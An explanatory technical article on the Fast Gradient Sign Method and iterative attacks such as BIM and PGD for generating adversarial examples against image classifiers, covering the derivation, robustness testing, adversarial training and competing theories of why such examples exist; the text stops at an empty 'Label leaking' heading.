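# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and constraint-aware input generation for testing robustness

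## Classifiers, gradients and robustness tests

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) is a technique for finding inputs on which a trained machine-learning model errs. It starts from an input the model classifies correctly and moves every feature by the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction increases the model's error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it as a faster replacement for an earlier search method, and engineers use it both to test models and to train more robust ones. FGSM limits only the size of the change, so the amounts in a changed tax record may no longer add up to the stated total. Constraint-aware input generation methods look for the same kind of error but also require the new input to meet conditions such as correct totals.

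### Scores, losses and two gradients

A classifier takes a list of numbers, the features, and returns one score for each class. The features of an image are pixel intensities, while those of a loan application might include income and age. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) write the classifier as a function f that maps features, scaled between 0 and 1, to a vector of class scores. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. In a neural network, f is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the sums through a simple function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

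For example, a classifier might use three features to choose between two classes, A and B. The score for A is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, and the score for B is always 0. For the input (0.2, 0.5, 0.8), which we assume belongs to A, the score for A is 0.3, so the classifier correctly chooses A.

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. It is usually calculated by turning the scores into probabilities (raising e to each score, then dividing by the sum of the results) and taking the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Here class A gets a probability of 57.4%, which makes the loss 0.554. Goodfellow and colleagues write the loss as J(θ, x, y), where θ is the weights, x is the input and y is the correct label.

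A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each quantity that may vary. Training uses the gradient of the loss over the weights, with the examples held fixed, to change the weights so that the loss falls. The input gradient gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each feature, with the weights held fixed. For the example above, the gradient over the three weights is (−0.085, −0.213, −0.340), a multiple of the input, and the input gradient is (−0.851, 0.426, −0.213), a multiple of the weights. The first entry of the input gradient is four times its third, so lowering x₁ slightly raises the loss four times as fast as lowering x₃ by the same amount. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives layer by layer, yields either gradient, so anyone who can train a network can also compute the direction in which changing an input raises the loss.

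### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies even though it is close to one the model classifies correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. An adversarial example need not involve an adversary. Huang and colleagues point out that the name is historical and that what matters is a mismatch between the model's decision and a person's. Their formal definition therefore states explicitly that a person must still give the changed input the same label as the original.

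No program can consult that judge for every candidate, so researchers usually measure distance instead and assume that inputs close enough together share a label. The largest change they allow is called the budget, written ε. For digital images, Goodfellow and colleagues base one choice of ε on the precision of the data. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Few other kinds of data have such a natural threshold.

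A budget also needs a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single feature. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 norm counts the features that changed, though it is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change leaves the count the same. Each of the following three changes to the input (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) pushes the score for A below zero and flips the answer to B.

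| Change | New score for A | Max norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ0 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.10, +0.10, −0.10) | −0.050 | 0.10 | 0.173 | 3 |
| (−0.12, +0.06, −0.03) | −0.015 | 0.12 | 0.137 | 3 |
| (−0.16, 0, 0) | −0.020 | 0.16 | 0.160 | 1 |

A max-norm budget of 0.1 allows only the first change, an ℓ2 budget of 0.15 allows only the second, and a limit of one changed feature allows only the third. A statement that a model is "robust at 0.1" therefore means little unless the norm is also given.

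Real cases differ in the same way. Huang and colleagues reproduce a traffic-light image whose label flips between red and green when one pixel changes. That change is tiny by the ℓ0 count but may be large by the max norm. They also cite a driving controller that steers the wrong way when rain appears in the image. Rain alters many pixels but would not make a driver steer differently, and a test with a small budget in any of the three norms could miss this failure.

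### Access to the model

Computing the input gradient directly requires the model's weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

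FGSM is a white-box method, which means it assumes full knowledge of the model. This is a strong assumption for an outside attacker, but the taxonomy justifies it as a way to examine the worst case. A company testing its own model normally has this knowledge already.

Black-box methods must work without access to the model's gradient. If the model's scores are available, a tester can estimate the gradient by moving each feature slightly up and then down and dividing the difference in score by the distance between the two points. This takes two queries per feature, or 1,568 for a full gradient on a 28-by-28-pixel image, so practical methods use shortcuts to reduce this number. If only the final label is available, the search can follow the boundary between two classes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A tester can also train a substitute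 model and use its gradients to generate inputs, which the original model often misclassifies too.

### Testing and verification

A classifier is locally robust at a given input if the same label has the highest score at every point within the budget around that input. An adversarial example is a concrete counterexample to this property. Testing searches for counterexamples, while verification tries to prove that none exist.

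The three-feature classifier is simple enough for both. A change of at most ε per feature can lower the score for A by at most (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε, or 3.5ε. At ε = 0.08 that is 0.28, less than the starting score of 0.3, so no input within the budget changes the label. This argument covers all of the infinitely many candidates without testing any of them. At ε = 0.1 the property fails, as the first row of the table shows. But a tester who drew changes at random from within that budget would find a counterexample only about once in 384 tries, because the counterexamples lie in one corner of the cube. That is still feasible in three dimensions, but with thousands of features random drawing becomes close to useless. This is the main reason to use a gradient to guide the search.

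Deep networks make proof much harder. Each ReLU unit either passes its sum on or blocks it, so an exact method may have to consider a number of cases that doubles with every unit. Huang and colleagues note that verification is typically NP-hard even for simple properties relating inputs to outputs, which means that no known algorithm stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows. One alternative is to compute an outer bound on everything the network could output for inputs within the budget. If the whole bound lies on the right side of the decision, the property holds. Otherwise, the network may still be robust, because the bound may be too loose to show it.

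Vassilev and colleagues trace the progress of verification tools from Reluplex, which handled small networks exactly, through AI2, the first to cover convolutional networks (the standard design for images), to later systems for larger models. They list scale, computing demands and the limited range of supported operations as remaining obstacles. Testing can't guarantee robustness, but it runs on models of industrial size. A counterexample proves that the model isn't robust. If a search finds none, one may still exist, and how strongly the result supports robustness depends on the search.

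### The first search and its cost

Attacks on simpler models came well before deep learning. By 2004, researchers had shown that small changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter. In 2013, two groups independently used gradient-based optimisation to create attacks. Battista Biggio and colleagues attacked linear classifiers, support vector machines and small neural networks, and Szegedy and colleagues attacked deep networks for images.

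Szegedy and colleagues asked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where f here returns the label itself and m is the number of pixels. The last condition keeps every pixel within its legal range. The condition on the label is the awkward one, since a label jumps from one class to another and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They therefore replaced it with a penalty and minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), still within the legal range. The loss measures how far the network is from answering l, and it does have a slope. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two aims. If c is too large, the change stays small but the label does not move; if it is too small, the label moves at the price of needless distortion. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*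 (2016) restates the same search with the squared distance in place of |r|.

The optimiser was L-BFGS, which uses a few recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves. It computes a new input gradient at every iteration, and the whole minimisation runs again for each value of c that the search tries. The penalty would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex, with a single valley, but a neural network's loss has many valleys, so the result is approximate.

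The method worked on every sample tested. The image network AlexNet labelled a set of altered photographs "ostrich", although a viewer could hardly tell them from the originals. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a root-mean-square distortion of 0.058 per pixel, with pixels running from 0 to 1, reduced a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to 0% accuracy on its own training set. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. This comparison rules out a general sensitivity to noise as the explanation, since only changes in particular directions made the network fail.

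Different models shared some of those directions. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on the first half fooled a network trained on the second 5.9% of the time. Increasing the distortion to 0.1 raised this to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. These results were early evidence that black-box attacks could use a substitute model.

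The obvious next step was to add adversarial examples to the training data. Training needs new examples continually, because the weights keep changing and old counterexamples become outdated. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, this was impractical at the time because the optimisation in the inner loop required too much computation. FGSM replaced the repeated minimisations and the search over c with one input gradient per example.

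### Gradient methods among robustness tests

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, covers these attacks alongside methods from ordinary software testing. Coverage-guided fuzzing mutates existing inputs and favours those that exercise new parts of the system. Metamorphic testing checks known relations between outputs, such as sin x = sin(x + 2π) for a sine function. Differential testing gives two systems the same input and treats any disagreement as a possible fault. These categories overlap with gradient-based attacks, since one differential method for neural networks uses gradients to find inputs on which the two systems disagree.

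All of them face what testers call the oracle problem, which is that nobody knows the right answer for a newly made input. Adversarial attacks get around it by reusing the original input's label, which is correct only if the new input still belongs to the same class.

Within the attacks, ETSI rates each technique by computing cost, by economy in queries to the model and by the quality of its examples, where quality mostly means closeness to the original. A selection:

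| Technique | Knowledge of the model | Computational efficiency | Query efficiency | Quality of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | full | low | low | medium |
| FGSM | full | high | high | low |
| Basic iterative method / Projected Gradient Descent | full | low | high | medium |
| Carlini/Wagner | full | low | low | very high |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary attack | full | high | medium | very high |
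| Boundary Attack | zero | low | low | medium |

The ratings are rough, and the catalogue offers guidance on technique rather than a list of obligations. ETSI (2026) announced a separate standard for baseline security requirements, EN 304 223, in January of that year. Still, the catalogue's row for FGSM describes the method's trade-off fairly. FGSM is the only technique in this selection rated high for both kinds of efficiency, and the only one whose examples are rated low. The three-feature case shows why. FGSM makes the kind of change listed first in the table of norms, which alters both x₁ and x₃ by the full 0.10, although the score falls by 0.20 for x₁ and only 0.05 for x₃.

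## The gradient sign step

FGSM approximates the loss as a linear function of the features near the original input. Under this approximation, the change that increases the loss most within a max-norm budget has an exact formula, which uses only the sign of each entry in the input gradient.

### Deriving the step

Let g be the input gradient at x, with one entry gᵢ for each feature. For a small change η,

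J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g·η,

where g·η stands for the sum g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ. The loss at x is fixed, so the task is to

maximise g·η subject to |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The max norm limits each feature separately, so moving one feature by the full ε leaves every other feature's allowance untouched. The largest sum therefore comes from making each term as large as possible. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ηᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is ηᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. If gᵢ is zero, the feature has no effect at this level of approximation, and FGSM leaves it alone because the sign of zero is zero. This gives

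η = ε · sign(g), with a gain of g·η = ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values.

For example, let g = (0.8, −0.3, 0.05) and ε = 0.1. The step is (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1), and the predicted gain in loss is 0.08 + 0.03 + 0.005 = 0.115. Scaling the gradient down until no feature changes by more than ε would give the change (0.1, −0.0375, 0.00625) and a gain of only 0.092, because the second and third features would change by much less than the full ε they change by in the sign step.

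The signs come from the choice of norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that, in general, the largest first-order gain is ε times the size of the gradient g, measured in the dual of the norm that limits the change. The dual of the max norm is the ℓ1 norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so under an ℓ2 budget the best change points along g itself, and a budget of 0.1 gives a gain of 0.086 in the example. If the budget limits the total size of the changes, the best choice puts the whole change into the feature with the steepest slope, for a gain of 0.08.

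### The procedure and its targeted version

To apply FGSM to an input x with correct label y:

1. Run the model on x and compute the loss J(θ, x, y).
2. Backpropagate as far as the input to obtain g.
3. Replace each entry of g with +1, −1 or 0, according to its sign.
4. Multiply the result by ε and add it to x.
5. If a feature has left its legal range, reset it to the nearest legal value.
6. Run the model on the new input and check whether the label has changed.

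Step 5 isn't part of the original formula, but implementations for images usually need it. The derivation still holds because one feature's legal range doesn't restrict the others, so the best choice for each feature is still the farthest allowed point in the right direction.

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish non-targeted attacks, where any wrong answer will do, from targeted ones, where the attacker wants a particular mistake. The procedure above is non-targeted. To aim at a chosen class t, the tester computes the loss as if t were the correct label and moves so as to reduce it:

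η = −ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t)),

where ∇ₓ denotes the gradient over the input. With only two classes the two versions give the same step, because whatever makes one class less likely makes the other more likely. With ten classes they usually differ. Reaching one particular class can never need a smaller budget than reaching any wrong class, so targeted attacks are the harder kind. Goodfellow and colleagues used a targeted sign step only in an appendix, where they pushed random noise towards the class "airplane".

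### How small changes add up

For a linear score w·x, the sign step changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn for n features with average absolute weight m. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so with m = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the score changes by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. In a two-class model, this is enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 99.3% to 0.7%.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because the pixels' contributions mostly cancel. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random and the weights are equal, the typical change is ε × m × √n, or 0.35, which is 28 times smaller than the change from the sign step. Goodfellow and colleagues use the term "accidental steganography" for the way a model responds to a faint signal aligned with its weights but not to much stronger signals that aren't aligned.

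Under the formula, vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of features n only if m stays the same as n grows. In practice, engineers start training with smaller weights when a unit has more inputs, to keep its output in a workable range. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that typical weights then shrink like 1/√n, so the effect of the step grows like √n. Doubling an image's width and height would therefore double the effect, whereas it would quadruple if m stayed the same. They proved the √n growth for a broad class of untrained ReLU networks, almost regardless of architecture.

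They then checked whether the growth persists after training. They enlarged the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, to widths of up to 256 pixels by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. The ℓ1 norm of the input gradient still grew with √n, while accuracy on unaltered images did not depend on size. Training on adversarial examples reduced the growth, and enough of this training removed it, so high dimension alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a trained model is.

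### Exact for logistic regression, approximate for deep networks

Logistic regression is a two-class model with a single weighted sum, w·x + b. If y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, its loss is ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). This is a curve, so the linear approximation misjudges the amount by which the loss rises. But the loss always rises as y(w·x + b) falls, and the sign step lowers that quantity by ε‖w‖₁, more than any other change within the budget can. The worst possible loss is therefore exactly

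ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

The three-feature classifier from the previous section behaves this way. At ε = 0.1, the linear estimate of the gain is 0.149, and the true gain is 0.164. The estimate is about a tenth too low, but no other permitted change produces a larger gain. For a model of this kind, FGSM amounts to verification, because if the sign step doesn't change the label, no other change within the budget can.

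This guarantee does not hold for a deep network, because ReLU units switch on and off as the input moves, and each switch can change the gradient. The vector g describes the network exactly only in the region around x where no unit switches. Outside that region, some entries of g may have the wrong sign, so a failed step does not rule out a successful perturbation elsewhere within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that networks are linear enough for the step to work anyway. They argued that designers choose ReLUs and similar units because near-linear behaviour makes training easier, and that this choice also makes the networks vulnerable to a linear attack.

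### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the step on undefended image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. These included a softmax classifier, which is logistic regression extended to several classes, and a maxout network, in which each unit returns the largest of several weighted sums. They also included a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear because its units respond strongly only near particular points in the input space.

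| Data | Model | ε | Error after the step | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | RBF network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| MNIST, 3s against 7s only | logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% before the attack. On MNIST, ε = 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the change is easy to see. The justification for such a large change is that nearly every MNIST pixel represents either "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 value of ε applies to rescaled pixels with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not directly comparable to the MNIST value.

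In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, correctly labelled a photograph as a panda. After a sign step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the image a gibbon with high confidence, although the two pictures look identical. On GoogLeNet's pixel scale, this ε corresponds to the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record. This case is much closer to the original idea of an adversarial example than the visibly speckled digits are.

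Combining models did little to help. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of examples aimed at the whole group and 87.9% of examples aimed at just one member. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of model make the same mistakes, using examples made for a maxout network. When both the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout network and an RBF network. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the linear classifier for that task. The higher agreement with the linear model fits this explanation, though 54.3% is also high for a model that is supposed to be different.

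Because the step is so cheap, they could generate new adversarial examples throughout training. They minimised an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss after a sign step:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε sign(g), y).

Adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on two kinds of random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% and 90.4%. Adversarial training also reduced the error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network with a revised stopping rule averaged 0.78%. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

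To first order, the second term equals J + ε‖g‖₁, so the mixture is approximately J + (ε/2)‖g‖₁. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use this to show that training on small sign steps amounts to penalizing the size of the input gradient. However, the 17.9% figure measures resistance only to the one-step attack used in training, and iterated attacks later proved much harder to resist.

### The linear explanation

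Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks are too linear. Linear behaviour in a space with many dimensions is enough to produce them. Before 2014, the leading guess was that they came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues compared them to the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. In this view, tiny pockets of error surround each image. However, a simple softmax classifier has no such pockets and is also vulnerable.

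A scan along one line supported this. It started from an image of a 4, moved in the sign direction by increasing amounts, and recorded the scores of all ten digits. The scores formed long straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. Errors therefore filled a broad region, which helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. A second model with a slightly different boundary will often get the same points wrong.

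The linear approximation also gives a rough idea of how broad the region is. Suppose the best step of a given ℓ2 length raises the loss ten times as much as an error requires. A step of the same length in another direction is then sufficient to cause an error if it raises the loss by a tenth of that maximum. Up to 100 mutually perpendicular directions can meet this condition, because the squares of their fractions of the maximum increase add up to at most one. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) used this kind of first-order reasoning to look for many perpendicular adversarial directions around a single input.

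The explanation is still used, although it has faced serious objections for a decade. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), for instance, presents the success of FGSM as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is a basic consequence of linearity in high dimensions.

### Objections from linear models

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the εmn argument accounts only for the change in the score. That change grows with n, but so does the score itself, provided that weights and pixels keep the same distribution. The ratio of the change to the score is what matters, and it stays constant.

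They tested this on 3s and 7s, using a linear support vector machine (a classifier that seeks a wide gap between the classes). They trained one model on digits of 28 by 28 pixels and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making the models misclassify 99% of the digits took perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both work out to about 0.16 per pixel, so having fifty times as many dimensions made the attack no easier. This seems to contradict the √n growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found with enlarged photographs. Regularisation, which penalises large weights or gradients, may explain the difference. The support vector machine was regularised, and in the photograph experiments enough adversarial training, which acts as a gradient penalty, also removed the growth.

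Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and give equal weight to all 5,000 pixels on the right. If those weights equal 1, a sign step with ε = 0.25 moves the score by 1,250, which is huge compared with the MNIST calculation. But a black image's score starts 2,500 away from the boundary, so the label changes only at ε = 0.5, when the right half is mid-grey and a person couldn't tell which class it belongs to. Linearity and high dimension are therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

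Their alternative explanation is that the class boundary runs too close to the data. Take two classes at the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with no variation in the second feature. The boundary x₁ = 0 separates them and lies at a distance of 1 from each. The boundary x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 also separates them, but lies only about 0.1 from each. Because the data don't vary along x₂, this tilt doesn't reduce accuracy, so training for accuracy alone doesn't prevent it. In experiments with support vector machines, weak regularisation allowed strong tilting and strong adversarial examples, while heavy regularisation limited both. This explains better when linear models are vulnerable, but it doesn't by itself establish that the same mechanism dominates in deep networks, where the mathematics is much harder.

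### Is the network linear along the step?

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the premise directly. A ReLU network divides the input space into many pieces and is linear on each one. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point where the straight line between two inputs crosses from one piece to the next. If the linear explanation held in its strictest form, an image and its FGSM counterpart would lie on the same piece.

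The lines from images to their FGSM counterparts crossed many linear pieces, and usually more than lines of the same length in random directions, which is the opposite of what the "too linear" explanation suggests. For normally trained networks on one of the two image sets tested, the median ratio of FGSM crossings to random crossings was 1.36. The lower quartile was 0.99, so for roughly a quarter of the images the FGSM line crossed no more pieces than a random one.

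Crossing many linear pieces would matter little if the slope barely changed between them, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the rest of the line. The average error exceeded 250%, and they concluded that the linear approximation is poor over the length of the step. They also found that adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance, so the robust networks were more linear.

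This is strong evidence against the claim that excess linearity causes adversarial examples, but weaker evidence against the step. The error figure mixes changes in the gradient's length with changes in its direction. A gradient that kept its direction but grew to three and a half times its length would also be off by 250%, and FGSM would increase the loss more than predicted. The step works if most of the important signs stay correct, which is a much looser requirement than a constant gradient.

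Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, raise the related objection that the linear theory does not easily explain why iterated attacks work better than a single step. If the loss were linear throughout the budget, a single step would reach the worst point and further steps would gain nothing.

### Explanations based on what networks learn

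The linear argument explains how small changes add up, but not why a network is sensitive to them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute this sensitivity to the data. They use "features" to mean patterns that a model computes from the input, such as how furry an animal looks, rather than individual pixel values. Some patterns predict the correct class well on ordinary images but are so faint that a tiny change can reverse them. Training rewards accuracy, so networks learn these "non-robust" patterns along with the ones people use.

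To test this, they took training images and added small perturbations that made a standard network see a different class. They then relabelled each image with that wrong class, so a photograph that still plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on only these images and tested them on normal, correctly labelled ones. If adversarial perturbations were meaningless noise, the new networks should have learned nothing useful.

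| Training data | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Perturbed images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Perturbed images, wrong class determined by the true class | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10%. The last row gives the strongest evidence, because the visible content of its training images consistently indicates the wrong answer, so a network that relied on that content would do worse than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

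Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that kept mainly the patterns used by an adversarially trained model. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with considerable robustness. Neither the type of network nor the training method had changed, so this result is hard to explain if the near-linear design of networks is the only cause of adversarial examples. Non-robust patterns also suggest a different explanation for transfer: adversarial examples may work across separately trained models because those models learn the same faint signals. Consistent with this, architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were more susceptible to examples made for the original network.

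This account also has limits. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust patterns, so other causes must exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns are truly useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that adversarial examples arise at least partly because networks store more patterns than they have units. The stored patterns overlap, so an attacker can disturb one by nudging many unrelated ones.

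Salvatore and colleagues studied how much of the input space a network assigns to each class. They sampled images that a standard CIFAR-10 network placed in a given class with over 90% confidence. The samples varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A region that extends along nearly every dimension comes close to every image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, though this correlation doesn't establish which causes which. Even the most robust network had regions of about 250 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist.

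### What survives

The derivation of the sign step doesn't depend on any of these theories. The step is the best change under a linear approximation, whatever made the gradient large. For small budgets, this approximation appears to capture a large part of the vulnerability of real networks, though how much is still an open question.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks with different defences and tested them using iterated attacks, which do not rely on a single linear approximation, with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's input gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever defence it had. Penalising the gradient during training gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as training on iterated attacks.

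Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) found similar support in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). They allowed an iterated attack to change only a random subset of the pixels. A random tenth of the entries of g contributes on average a tenth of ‖g‖₁, so the linear formula predicts that changing 10% of the pixels by up to 0.1 will succeed about as often as changing all of them by up to 0.01. When they rescaled their results this way, the success curves for different subsets almost coincided.

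*Semantic Router* (2025) measured the error of the linear approximation in current multimodal models, which process both images and text. All the models were close to linear for small enough steps, but the error became substantial as the steps grew. A budget of 0.25 on MNIST is fifty times the 0.5% that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used, so evidence for the approximation at the smaller size provides little support for it at the larger one.

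Steep gradients spread over many features are thus a well-supported part of the explanation, but excessive linearity is not. A large drop in accuracy under FGSM is better evidence that the loss is steep than that it is linear, because a perfectly linear model with small weights would hardly react to the step, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robust networks were more linear than ordinary ones. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a study of images altered to make them useless for training, nevertheless treats the loss of accuracy under FGSM as a measure of how linear a network is.

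## Repeating the step, and when one step misleads

A single sign step may miss counterexamples because a deep network's input gradient can change within the perturbation budget. The simplest remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### The Basic Iterative Method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this remedy as the Basic Iterative Method (BIM). For an image x with correct label y and pixel values from 0 to 255, it works as follows:

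1. Set x₀ = x.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image xₜ.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α: x′ = xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)).
4. Clip to the budget. If a pixel is now more than ε away from its original value, reset it to the nearer of x − ε and x + ε.
5. Clip to the pixel range, as in FGSM. The result is xₜ₊₁.
6. Return to line 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

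Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 8 this gives ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of its budget.

Line 4 is a projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. A max-norm budget allows any point in a cube around the original image, and clipping each pixel separately finds the nearest point in that cube. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 250 may end anywhere from 242 to 255 after both clips. Under an ℓ2 budget, projection would shrink the whole change to the permitted length.

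In tests on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM roughly halved the accuracy of the classifier Inception v3 even at the smallest values of ε, but raising ε as far as 32 reduced accuracy little further. BIM caused more errors than FGSM when ε was below 48, and its changes to the images were subtler. FGSM caused more errors at very large values of ε, mainly because it made the images unrecognizable to people too.

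### Projected Gradient Descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used nearly the same procedure under the name Projected Gradient Descent (PGD):

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))),

where Π stands for the projection. The main difference is in the first line. PGD starts from a random point within the budget, so a tester can run it several times on the same image and keep the worst result. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale with steps of 2, taking 7 steps during training and up to 20 in testing. They then attacked the networks they had trained on PGD examples and recorded the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly after the attack.

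| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

A tester who stopped at FGSM would have overestimated the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by about ten percentage points.

More searching might have lowered these figures further. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, yet the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. The experiment can't rule out a rare, isolated point with a much higher loss, and it covered only a few networks.

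### Why one large step can overshoot

A loss with a single varying feature shows what the smaller steps gain. Suppose the feature already has its lowest legal value, so it can only rise, and let δ be the rise as a fraction of the budget. The loss is

L(δ) = 0.5 + 1.2δ − 1.5δ², for δ from 0 to 1.

With two classes, the label changes when the loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693. That happens for δ between roughly 0.22 and 0.58.

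At δ = 0 the slope is 1.2, so FGSM moves the feature up by the entire budget. The loss at δ = 1 is 0.2, lower than the 0.5 at δ = 0. The step overshot the peak, and the classifier is now more confident in the right answer than before the attack.

Steps of a quarter of the budget do better. The first reaches δ = 0.25, where the loss is 0.706 and the label has changed. The second reaches δ = 0.5, where the loss is 0.725. The slope is negative there, so the third step returns to 0.25, and the search then alternates between these two points, both of which are counterexamples.

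Small steps can also fail. If the loss dipped slightly just above δ = 0 before climbing, the first gradient would be negative, clipping would hold the feature in place, and BIM would never move. A random start would probably land beyond the dip. In real networks, both the overshoot and the local dip occur most often after training on single-step examples.

### Label leaking

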